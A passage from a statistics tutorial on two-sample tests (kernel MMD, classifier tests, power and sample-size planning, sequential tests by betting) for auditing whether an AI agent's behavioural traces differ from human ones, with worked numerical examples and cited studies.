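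When each trace can be reduced to one choice from a short list, the auditor can compare choice frequencies. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking which model an agent service uses, records which tool the agent picks in each of several prepared situations. Its kernel equals 1 if two records have the same situation and the same choice, and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the choice frequencies. If people pick three tools 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and an agent picks them 60%, 30% and 10%, the squared MMD is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02.

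This kernel gives little weight to rare choices. An increase from 1% to 3% counts as much as an increase from 50% to 52%, although it triples the frequency. Gretton and colleagues point out that Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared difference by the expected frequency, is optimal for the related problem of checking a sample against known frequencies. An auditor who cares about rare actions, such as deleting a file, has reason to prefer that weighting.

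A coarse kernel can have a single feature. Gao and colleagues mention one whose only feature is whether an answer passes an automatic check. An MMD test with that kernel compares success rates and ignores how the agent did the task.

### Embeddings and time-ordered data

Messages and long traces are hard to compare symbol by symbol. A common solution is to use a neural network to convert each text into a vector, called an embedding, and apply a standard kernel to the vectors. To detect hallucinations, *MMD-Flagger* (2025) similarly compares feature vectors that represent how a language model generated its outputs. It tries linear and Gaussian kernels, and sets the Gaussian bandwidth to the 25th percentile of the distances in separate calibration data, which is narrower than the median rule would give.

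The test can detect only differences that the embedding preserves. Liu and colleagues note that a Gaussian kernel applied to a network's output is characteristic only if the network never gives two different inputs the same vector. They also warn that features learned for another task help only if they capture the difference in question, which is hard to know in advance. For example, an embedding trained to represent a text's topic may discard typing errors and hesitations that might distinguish people from an agent.

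For traces with timings, the simplest method is to join all the steps into one long vector. *Speculative Sampling For Faster Molecular Dynamics* (2026) does this to check that a faster simulation follows the same distribution as the original. It compares 1,000 ten-step trajectories of a 108-atom copper crystal from each model, using a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. This method requires every trace to have the same number of steps, which is true of physical simulations but rarely of human computer use. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) extends MMD and the theory of characteristic kernels to whole curves, which would suit data such as a cursor's position over time.

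In both cases the whole trajectory is one observation. If an auditor has one long session from each side and treats each moment as an observation, the moments can't be shuffled freely because neighboring ones depend on each other. For such data, *ASK-NN* (2026), a paper on detecting drift in text, points to the wild bootstrap. This method sets the threshold by applying random weights to the terms of the statistic, and it has variants for dependent observations.

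### Choosing the kernel from the data

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect may want to use the data to choose the kernel. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) explains that choosing it on the same data used for the test leads to far too many false alarms, as does any search over statistics. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the kernel on one part of the data and testing on the rest, or by setting a threshold that accounts for all the kernels considered.

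Liu and colleagues train a "deep kernel" on one part of the data, then freeze it and run a permutation test on the other part. In a deep kernel, a neural network extracts features and a Gaussian kernel compares them. Training maximizes the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes power in large samples. Maximizing MMD² alone would favor multiplying the kernel by a large constant, which increases MMD² without changing the test. The full kernel also includes a simple Gaussian kernel on the raw data, which keeps it characteristic even if training goes badly.

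The table compares test power at the 0.05 level for the deep kernel and for a Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth tuned in the same way.

| Comparison | Samples per group | Tuned Gaussian | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and computer-generated digits | 200 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Real and computer-generated digits | 400 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Two photo collections (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1) | 1,000 to train, 1,031 to test | 0.32 | 0.74 |
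| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The learned kernel helped a great deal with images but hardly at all with the particle data, where each observation was only four numbers. Long traces are probably more like images, but none of these data sets contains behavior, and few auditors have hundreds of human sessions to spare for training. With too few sessions, the kernel fits chance patterns in the training data, according to *Meta Two-Sample Testing*. The last step of the published algorithm also needs changing, because it calculates the p-value as b/B, without the added ones, and so can return zero. Liu and colleagues show that some classifier tests are, in effect, MMD tests with a very simple learned kernel.

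Aggregation uses all of the data for testing. MMDAgg, which Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, computes the MMD for a collection of kernels, typically with bandwidths from narrow to wide, and rejects if the MMD for any kernel exceeds that kernel's threshold. A numerical search adjusts the thresholds together so that the overall false-alarm rate is α. According to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), MMDAgg's guaranteed power is close to the best possible over a wide class of smooth differences, even if the auditor doesn't know how smooth the difference is. In practice, according to *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025), combining several bandwidths means the test can detect both local and global differences.

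MMDAgg is practical with an ordinary number of resamples. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), which uses it as a baseline, ran it with two sets of 1,999 resamples, one to set the individual thresholds and the other to adjust them jointly.

With few traces, aggregating kernels is clearly better than splitting the data. Splitting the eight form-filling traces in half leaves two on each side for the test. With only six possible assignments, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.33. An auditor could instead combine the Gaussian and identical-counts kernels by taking the smaller of their two p-values and repeating this for every shuffle. The identical-counts kernel never gives a p-value below 0.43 on these data, so adding it leaves the combined p-value at 2/70. Adding more kernels usually reduces power somewhat, because each one is another chance for a false alarm and the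 thresholds have to rise to compensate.

### The witness function

A small p-value doesn't tell the auditor how the agent differs. The witness function gives some indication. For any trace t, it is the average similarity of t to the agent's traces minus its average similarity to the people's. A positive value means that t is more typical of the agent, and a negative value that it is more typical of the people. With the Gaussian kernel and σ = 3, the form-filling data give these values:

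| Checks | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.53 | −0.49 |

The function is correctly positive at low counts, where the agent's traces are, and negative at high counts, where the people's are. At four checks it is slightly positive, even though the only trace with four checks came from a person, because the kernel averages over neighboring counts. Its lowest value here is at seven checks, though no trace has seven. The function therefore shows broad regions where the agent and the people differ, but it can't be used to classify single traces.

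Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The plot shows that the Laplace distribution has higher density at the center and in the tails, while the normal distribution has higher density in between.

An auditor can't plot the witness function over all possible traces but can compute it for every recorded trace and read the ones with the highest and lowest values. If the kernel counts adjacent pairs of actions, the witness function is a weighted sum of those counts, and each weight is the difference between the agent's average count and the people's. For the agent that tosses a coin every round, the weights are +2.25 for each of the two kinds of switch, from cooperation to defection and back, and −2.25 for each of the two kinds of repeat. This means the agent switches more often than people do. A kernel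 on embeddings doesn't give such weights, so the auditor has only a ranking of traces and has to guess what the ones at the top have in common.

The witness function is also never flat in practice, because two samples from the same population will produce peaks and troughs by chance. An auditor who looks for an explanation of them will probably find one. A significant MMD test shows that the distributions differ somewhere, but not that any particular peak reflects a real difference. One remedy is to compare the groups' average similarity at only a few points, chosen using one part of the data and tested on the rest. Liu and colleagues include tests of this type in their comparisons and suggest using them with a learned kernel to interpret a difference. Another remedy is to test parts of the trace separately. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*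 (2026) uses MMD tests this way to attribute a change in a multivariate series to particular components after a detector has found it.

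## Classifier tests

An auditor can also train a program to tell agent traces from human ones, then check whether it succeeds on traces it has not seen. If the agent and the people behave alike, no program can do better than guessing. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into groups, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the classifier two-sample test in five steps:

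1. Label every agent trace 1 and every human trace 0, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the traces and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. For any trace, it gives an estimated probability that the trace came from the agent.
4. Count how many test traces the classifier labels correctly, reading a probability above one half as "agent".
5. Compare this count with the binomial distribution, which gives the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

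With 100 test traces, 60 correct labels give a p-value of 0.028 and 58 give 0.067, so a significant result at the 0.05 level requires at least 59. The auditor may try several classifiers first, but only on the training set.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) applies this test to small language models that play customers in text conversations. High accuracy means the classifier can easily tell simulated customers from real ones, which counts against the simulator.

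*On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (Friedman, 2003) had described a more general version. A classifier scores every trace, and any ordinary two-sample test for a single variable then compares the agent's scores with the people's. Friedman expected the choice of classifier to matter much more than the choice of test. Methods based on similarity suit differences spread over many features, while decision trees suit differences in only a few.

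Simulations in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) fit this advice. The simulations compared two groups of 100 samples, with 100 features per sample. When the groups differed in one feature, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached a theoretical benchmark for power. When all 100 features differed slightly, a support vector machine, a kernel method, came close to the benchmark.

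### Accuracy, AUC and predicted probability

Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was. Suppose that it gives four agent traces in the test set probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, and four human traces 0.55, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. It mislabels two traces, both narrowly. The AUC is the share of agent–human pairs in which the agent trace has the higher score, which is 15 of 16 here. The auditor can also compare the average probabilities, 0.69 for the agent and 0.34 for the people. Shuffling the labels of the eight test traces gives these one-sided p-values:

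| Score | Value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Difference in average probability | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The binomial comparison can lose further information. Suppose an agent behaves like people except that in a tenth of its runs it deletes a file, which no person ever does. The best classifier labels those runs "agent" and everything else "human". If the test set has 50 traces from each side and five of the agent's include a deletion, the classifier gets 55 of 100 right, for a binomial p-value of 0.18. But a classifier that labels 95 of these traces "human" can only get between 45 and 55 right, so 55 is the best possible result. Shuffling the test labels takes this into account and gives a p-value of 0.028.

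Using the classifier's confidence usually gives a test more power than using only its accuracy, but not always. Liu and colleagues compared tests of accuracy with tests of the difference in average classifier score. For two collections of photographs, the accuracy test had a power of 0.45 and the score test 0.53. For particle collisions, the score test had more power with 3,000 samples per group (0.40 against 0.26) but less with 5,000 (0.45 against 0.59).

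The classification-probability test of Cai and colleagues uses the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a trace came from the agent. When the two groups are the same size, the true odds equal the trace's likelihood under the agent's distribution divided by its likelihood under the people's. The test statistic is the average log odds over the agent's traces. If the true probabilities were known, no other test could have more power. But a classifier only estimates them, and a few overconfident estimates can dominate the average. A probability of 0.999 has log odds of 6.9, compared with 0.4 for a probability of 0.6.

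In the simulations with 100 features, Cai and colleagues found this test more powerful than accuracy tests with the same type of classifier. This may be partly because they trained each classifier in the accuracy tests on only half of the samples.

Plain accuracy can also mislead when the groups differ in size. With 900 agent runs and 100 human traces, a classifier that labels everything "agent" is right 90% of the time. Testing accuracy against shuffled labels is still valid, since the classifier will also score about 90% on shuffled data, but a real difference has little room to raise the score. An auditor can instead discard surplus agent runs, average the two groups' accuracies, or use the AUC. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the AUC because it does not require groups of equal size, and reports that it may also give more power.

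### A classifier test is also a kernel test

Liu and colleagues prove that an accuracy test is an MMD test with a particular kernel. Once the classifier is trained, this kernel equals 1/4 if the classifier labels both traces "agent" and 0 otherwise. The kernel has a single feature, which is 1/2 for a trace labeled "agent" and 0 for a trace labeled "human". The MMD is the difference between this feature's averages in the two groups.

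Suppose that the classifier labels 80% of agent traces and 30% of human traces "agent". The feature averages 0.40 for the agent and 0.15 for the people, so the MMD is 0.25. The accuracy is the average of 80% and 70%, or 75%, which is also 0.25 above chance. In general,

MMD = |accuracy − 1/2|.

If the kernel is instead the product of the two traces' scores, the MMD is the difference in average score.

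A classifier test therefore reduces everything it learned in training to one feature before comparing the test traces, while a deep kernel compares them on many learned features. This probably explains much of the deep kernel's advantage on the two photo collections, where its power was 0.74. The accuracy test, however, gives a result that is easy to interpret, such as "the classifier identified 75% of traces correctly".

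### Valid p-values with cross-validation

Splitting the traces once leaves fewer for both training and testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the auditor divides the traces into k parts, or folds, and trains k classifiers, each on all folds but one. Each classifier then labels the traces in the fold it did not train on, so every trace receives one label. With five folds, each classifier trains on 80% of the traces. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) favors this approach over a single split for an AUC-based test, because a better-trained classifier makes the test less conservative.

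The scores from different folds are not independent, because the classifiers share most of their training data and each fold also helps to train the classifiers for the others. This makes a binomial test unreliable. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* applied the test to 1,000 simulated data sets with no real difference. It never rejected at the 0.05 level, although about 50 rejections were expected. Testing each block of data ten times and counting every result as a new observation greatly overstated significance.

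Researchers often overlook this dependence. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies that used cross-validation to compare models' performance and found that 97% treated the folds as independent. In simulations, the two most common tests gave false positives about 19% of the time instead of 5%, and 77% of the time when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. Comparing two models differs from comparing two groups of traces, but the error has the same cause.

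A permutation test solves the problem if the auditor repeats the whole procedure for each shuffle. After computing the original cross-validated score, the auditor shuffles the labels, retrains all the classifiers and recomputes the score. The auditor must also repeat any step that used the labels, such as selecting features or tuning settings. With five folds, the original run and 999 shuffles require training 5,000 classifiers.

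With a single split, keeping the trained classifier and shuffling only the test labels takes less computation than retraining after every shuffle. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out that this tests whether one particular classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether the method can learn any classifier that does. They prefer retraining but expect little difference in practice. For a large neural network that takes hours to train, shuffling only the test labels is the sensible option.

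If the classifier is retrained on each shuffle, it can validly be scored on its own training data, as Friedman noted, because the scores on shuffled data are inflated in the same way. But a classifier flexible enough to memorize its training data will score 100% on the real data and on every shuffle, so the p-value will always be 1.

Cross-validation can also produce scores far below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a brain-imaging experiment with two conditions, A and B, in each of four runs. The measurement is 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so both average 15. If the researcher holds out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 in the remaining runs and B averages 13.3. The classifier learns that high values mean A and mislabels both held-out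 trials. The same happens with every run, so the accuracy is 0%. An auditor who alternates whether the agent or a person goes first on each website could get a similarly low score, which would not be evidence that the agent behaves like people.

### Splitting by person and by task

A classifier may recognize individuals instead of learning how the groups differ. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* describes a hypothetical study of two healthy people, who walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person supplies ten recordings and the researcher splits the recordings at random, the classifier can match every test recording to a person in the training data, so it scores 100%. If the researcher puts all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, accuracy falls to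 about 50%.

The effect can be almost as large in real data. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, studied voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. They randomly reassigned the diagnoses, giving all of a person's recordings the same label, and split the recordings at random into training and test sets. Although the labels had no medical meaning, the classifiers' AUC was typically 0.95, no worse than with the true diagnoses. The effect was weaker with more people, because individuals became harder to recognize.

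A real difference between groups can also look much larger than it is. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2018), ten people looked at faces and ten others looked at houses. A classifier identified the type of picture from brain recordings with 82.4% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the labels while keeping each person's recordings together, accuracy still averaged 78.5%. The difference was still significant, but only barely.

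An auditor with many traces from a few people should keep each person's traces together in either the training set or the test set. Runs of an agent with the same user profile should also stay together, since a classifier can learn to recognize a profile. As in any permutation test, the auditor must also shuffle labels in a way that accounts for how the traces are grouped. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) shows that a classifier test gives invalid p-values if the analyst shuffles labels across batches of related examples.

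Holding out whole tasks, for example by training on eight tasks and testing on two others, shows whether the differences a classifier learns carry over to new tasks. A classifier trained and tested on the same ten tasks may learn that the agent always picks the cheapest flight in task 7. That difference is real, but it may not hold in other tasks.

### When a classifier succeeds for the wrong reason

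A classifier uses any difference that improves its accuracy, including differences in how the auditor collected the data. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate people, simple bots and AI agents in web browsing. The classifiers identified agents perfectly in all 30 training runs, but the human recordings came from a public data set of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. The agent recordings came from Claude filling in forms, reading pages and doing other tasks.

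The agent also controlled the browser through Playwright, which does not produce the small, continuous pointer and wheel movements of a physical mouse. The researchers concluded that the classifiers were detecting the absence of these movements, not the agent's reasoning. This signal helps websites detect automated visitors but distracts an auditor who wants to know whether an agent makes decisions as people do.

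Recording systems can leave many such clues. One log may round times to the nearest second while the other records milliseconds. If the people took part in March and the agent ran in June, the date alone separates them perfectly. People on phones scroll differently from an agent in a desktop browser. In conversations, a classifier can also use the other party's replies, for example if real customers talked to last year's assistant and simulated customers talk to its successor. Deleting the assistant's replies removes only part of the clue, because customers respond to what the assistant tells them.

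Message length is a harder case because it is part of behavior. If simulated customers write twice as much as real ones, the difference is genuine, but it may be so easy to detect that the classifier learns little else. Comparing only messages of similar length shows whether other differences remain.

The best protection is to record both groups in the same way. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) had 30 people visit the same web pages as the agents and told both groups to interact with each page once. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies the language model behind a browser agent, leaves out network addresses and other server data and limits each trace to a single website. It also repeats the test with a second version of the software that connects the model to the browser.

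Several control analyses can reveal shortcuts that remain:

- **Compare the reference population with itself.** If the auditor randomly divides the people into two groups, the test should reject in about 5% of repetitions. Dividing them by recording date or device is more revealing. If a classifier can separate people recorded in March from people recorded in June, recording conditions may also help it to separate people from the agent.
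- **Train on the suspect fields alone.** Görgen and colleagues recommend running the identical analysis on features of the experiment's design, such as trial order, and on simulated data with no difference. A classifier that succeeds using only dates and browser versions shows that the groups were not comparable.
- **Remove the suspect fields and retrain.** Removing one field at a time may not be enough. When Choudhary and colleagues removed the share of clicks that arrived without any preceding pointer movement, the classifier still caught every agent, because other features carried the same information.
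- **Test on unseen tasks.** A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the classifier relied on the content of particular tasks. This control does not catch a difference in log format, which is the same in every task.

### Feature importance as an explanation

Once a test has rejected the null hypothesis, the classifier can help explain why. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest reading the test traces that the classifier labeled most and least confidently, and checking which features most influenced its predictions. Friedman recommends decision trees for this purpose because they produce simple rules. A tree might show that most traces with fewer than three checks and no pause longer than two seconds come from the agent.

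These explanations describe one classifier, and another may do equally well with different features. Choudhary and colleagues used two search methods to find the smallest set of features that detected every agent. Both methods chose the rate of mouse events, but one added the share of clicks without preceding movement and the other added the variation in click duration. A low importance score for a feature therefore doesn't show that the groups are alike on it, since the classifier may have used a related feature instead.

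The search also turned up a classifier that used only the straightness of the cursor's path and caught every agent because it labeled every trace "agent".

After the most important difference is fixed, a classifier may still be able to use another. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) compared social media posts by people and language models. Before the researchers optimized the models' output, hashtags and emoji were among the main clues. Afterward, average word length was the most important feature, and a classifier could still tell the human and model posts apart.

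### What a score near chance means

A score near chance means that this classifier found no difference in these data, but another classifier might find one. CIFAR-10.1 is a collection of photographs meant to match an older collection, CIFAR-10. Its creators ran essentially an accuracy test on the two and did not reject the null hypothesis. A test using the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues usually did reject it on the same collections.

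The features matter as much as the classifier. Logistic regression, a common classifier, adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. If its only features are the ten separate choices in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, no set of weights can separate the people from the agent that tosses a coin every round, however many traces it is given. If the auditor adds the number of switches between cooperation and defection as a feature, the same method can reach 99.9% accuracy.

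The amount of data also limits what a classifier can find. *DIAL* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of several simulated users, with 1,600 sessions for training and 400 for testing. Using the same settings and numbers of sessions for each one makes the accuracies easier to compare. With 400 test sessions, accuracy has to reach about 54% to be significantly above chance at the 0.05 level, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% would usually score below that threshold.

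A near-chance score is even weaker evidence if it comes from a language model that was only prompted to judge. *SimulatorArena* (2025), for example, shows GPT-4o two conversations and asks which one involved the real user, then repeats the question with the order reversed. Unlike a trained classifier, such a judge has not learned from labeled traces of the two groups, so it may miss a difference that a few hundred examples would make obvious. It may also detect a difference but assign the labels the wrong way round, so *MIMESIS* (2026) measures how far the judge's accuracy is from 50% in either direction. A judge that is right 10% of the time separates the groups as well as one that is right 90% of the time.

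## How many traces a test needs

The power of an accuracy test depends on how often the classifier is right and how many held-out traces it labels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula by comparing two normal distributions. If the classifier is only guessing, its accuracy on n held-out traces has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). A one-sided test at level α therefore rejects when the accuracy exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the observed accuracy has mean 1/2 + ε and variance (1/4 − ε²)/n. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is

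power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 80% power, the expression inside Φ has to equal 0.842, which gives

n = ((z/2 + 0.842 √(1/4 − ε²)) / ε)².

A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% has ε = 0.2, so n is ((0.822 + 0.386)/0.2)² = 36.5, or 37 traces.

| True accuracy | Held-out traces for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 75% | 23 |
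| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 617 |
| 52% | about 3,860 |

Halving the classifier's advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of traces.

The formula does not account for the number of correct labels being a whole number. With 37 traces, the exact binomial test requires 24 correct labels and has 81% power. With 38 traces, it requires 25, and the power drops to 77%.

These numbers don't include the traces needed to train the classifier. An auditor with a fixed number of traces has to divide them between training and testing. Suppose the auditor has 100 traces, and the classifier reaches 70% accuracy after training on 80 of them but only 65% after training on 50. Testing the more accurate classifier on the remaining 20 traces gives a power of 56%, while testing the less accurate one on the remaining 50 gives 69%.

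### Accuracy tests and direct tests

Ramdas and colleagues worked out how much power an accuracy test loses in a well-understood case, where both groups have normally distributed features with the same variances and correlations, and only the means differ. The direct test for this case is Hotelling's test, which extends the t-test to many features at once. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of traces, an accuracy test with a linear classifier needs a constant multiple of the traces that the best possible test needs. That multiple is at least √π, or about 1.77, so the accuracy test needs at least 177 traces where the direct test needs 100.

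In their formula, splitting the data in half accounts for a factor of 1.41 in the loss, and counting correct labels instead of using the classifier's scores accounts for a factor of 1.25. An even split is best here when the groups are the same size. Putting 80% of the traces in the training set raises the overall factor to about 2.2. The accuracy test does relatively better when the features have heavy tails.

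A constant factor matters little with thousands of traces, but it can be decisive with forty. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues simulated 40 observations with 23 features each in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016). Tests that compared the groups' means directly usually had more power than accuracy tests with the same false-alarm rate. One cause is that accuracy on 40 observations can take only about 40 values, so the test often can't use its full 5% allowance for false alarms. Breaking ties at random helped only slightly. Repeatedly drawing the training set with replacement helped more, but accuracy tests still had less power.

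They found a similar gap in brain scans of about 200 people, who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. A direct test found 1,232 regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. An accuracy test found 441, of which the direct test also found 399. Both tests used the same shuffles and correction for multiple testing.

Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude that accuracy tests are never optimal, but their simulations mostly concern differences in means, which favors tests designed to find them. Even those tests lost their advantage when the means differed in a direction in which the data varied little. Classifiers did better on other data. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared scientific papers from different fields, with 138 to 394 papers in the test set, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of fields, while an MMD test had a power of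 0.88 to 1.00. Cai and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 with 100 features, one of which had a differently shaped distribution in each group but the same mean and variance. A random forest, scored by its predicted probabilities, detected the difference much more often than the other tests, while an MMD test essentially failed.

*Minimax optimal testing via classification* (Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy) shows that, in theory, classifier tests can also come close to the best possible sample size in a wider range of problems. The practical advice of Ramdas and colleagues seems right for auditors. A test designed for a particular kind of difference is better when data are scarce and the auditor can say what kind to expect, while a flexible classifier is better when data are plentiful and complex and the difference is hard to specify.

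### The cost of extra features

Adding features to a test raises its power only if the agent and people differ enough on those features. Suppose that the features are independent and normally distributed with known variances, and that the agent differs from people by half a standard deviation in one of them. An auditor who tests that feature alone needs 63 traces per group for 80% power in a two-sided test. Testing it jointly with nine features that do not differ requires 130 traces per group, and testing it with 99 such features requires about 325. But if all ten features in the smaller joint test differed by half a standard deviation, 13 traces per group would be enough.

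Kernel and distance tests have the same problem, although some researchers had believed otherwise. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace part of this belief to a confusion between estimating the MMD and testing whether it is zero. The estimation error has a bound that does not depend on the number of features, but the MMD itself can shrink as features are added, so an error of the same size may hide it.

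They also point out that simulations can show almost any trend in power, depending on how the difference between the groups changes as features are added. In one common design, the two groups' means differ by one unit in every feature, so each new feature makes the groups easier to separate, and power falls very slowly. Reddi and colleagues instead kept the total information about the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, constant. For normal distributions, this meant a difference of one unit in the first feature and none in the others. The power of the MMD test then fell as features were added, for every bandwidth they tried. Setting the bandwidth by the median rule worked best for normal distributions, but wider bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions.

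A text embedding can have hundreds of coordinates, and a difference in behavior, such as how often an agent apologizes, may affect only a few directions among them. With a small sample, it is therefore usually better to choose a few features in advance, from theory or from separate data. However, the test then can't detect differences in anything the auditor left out.

### Repeated traces from the same person

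All these numbers assume independent traces. If each person supplies m traces, and any two traces from the same person have a correlation of ρ on the feature of interest, the variance of the average is larger than for independent traces by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Ten people with ten traces each and a correlation of 0.3 give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 100 traces then carry as much information about the average as roughly 27 independent traces (100/3.7). The table shows other ways to collect traces with the same correlation.

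| People | Traces per person | Total traces | Equivalent independent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |

The last row shows that recording the same ten people for longer adds little. The equivalent number can't exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, however many traces they supply. Recruiting ten more people and recording each of the twenty five times gives a larger equivalent number with a tenth of the traces.

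The design effect differs between features. Typing speed probably varies a lot between people and little within one person, so the correlation between traces from the same person is high. The number of errors on a form may depend more on luck, which would make the correlation lower. An auditor who plans to test several features should use the highest correlation. The same calculation applies to an agent that runs repeatedly with the same user profile, if the claim is about the whole set of profiles.

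### Pairing and extra agent runs

Some tasks take longer or need more checks than others, and this variation makes a difference between the groups harder to see. The auditor can remove much of it by having the agent and a person do each task and analyzing the difference between their results. If the two results on a task have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the average difference by 1 − r. In the example with a difference of half a standard deviation, the auditor needs 63 separate traces per group without pairing, but only 32 pairs if the correlation is 0.5. If it is 0.1, the auditor still needs 57 pairs.

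Pairing requires the agent to do the same tasks as the people, under the same conditions. This can be difficult if the website has changed since the human traces were recorded. Each person should also do only one task, because traces from the same person are correlated.

Human traces usually cost far more than agent runs, so an auditor with few human traces may want to compensate with more agent runs. In the direct tests that Ramdas and colleagues analyze, power depends on the group sizes through n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁). With 20 human traces, extra agent runs have the following effect.

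| Agent runs | Equivalent to two equal groups of |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 27 |
| 80 | 32 |
| 200 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 39 |

Adding agent runs can never make the test better than one with two groups of 40 traces. Four runs per human trace give 60% of the possible gain, and few auditors have reason to use many more.

The gain from extra agent runs is even smaller if the agent varies less than people do. With standard deviations of 1 for the agent and 3 for people, and 20 traces from each, the variance of the difference in means is 1/20 + 9/20 = 0.5. Unlimited agent runs would reduce it only to 0.45. Very unequal group sizes also make a plain permutation test unreliable as a test of equal means, and can further reduce the power of an accuracy test.

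### Simulating power from pilot data

For most kernel and classifier tests there is no simple formula for the number of traces. Liu and colleagues give an approximation for MMD with n traces in each group:

power ≈ Φ(√n MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ)).

Here σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies when the groups differ, and r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimate. An auditor can estimate MMD², σ and r from a pilot. If the pilot gives an MMD² of 0.05, a σ of 0.3 and an r of 1.5, the test needs 74 traces per group for 80% power. The approximation is for large samples, and estimates from a small pilot will be poor.

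Simulation works for any test. Reddi and colleagues describe the basic procedure, which an auditor can adapt as follows:

1. Choose a sample size and a plausible difference between the agent and people.
2. Generate a data set of that size, for example by drawing people and agent runs from the pilot with replacement. Keep all of a person's traces together.
3. Run the whole planned test on it, including any training and all the shuffles.
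4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of repetitions in which the test rejects is the estimated power.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If each test uses 999 shuffles, the auditor computes the statistic a million times, which is easy if the statistic is a difference in means but not if each computation requires retraining a neural network.

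A simulation that draws its traces from a pilot treats every chance difference in the pilot as real, so it tends to overestimate power. If the pilot has only a few traces, the auditor should also simulate smaller differences than the one it shows. If the test uses a classifier, copies of the same pilot trace can end up in both the training set and the test set. Dividing the pilot's people between the two sets before drawing from each prevents this. The auditor can check the procedure by running the simulation with no difference between the groups, in which case the test should find one at most about 5% of the time.

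### Checking after every trace

An auditor who doesn't know how large the difference is may want to check the results as traces come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test produces too many false alarms. Five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the overall false alarm rate to about 14%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is almost certain.

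Tests by betting avoid this. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, describe an imaginary bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Each round has four steps:

1. Using only earlier traces, choose a function g that gives every trace a score between −1/2 and 1/2, with higher scores for traces that look like the agent's.
2. Choose a stake λ between −1 and 1, again using only earlier traces.
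3. Record one new agent trace x and one new human trace y.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)).

If the agent and people have the same distribution, the pair (x, y) is as likely as (y, x). The average of g(x) − g(y) is then zero, so the bettor can't expect to gain, whatever function and stake they choose. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. So for a 5% test, the auditor can check after every pair and reject as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

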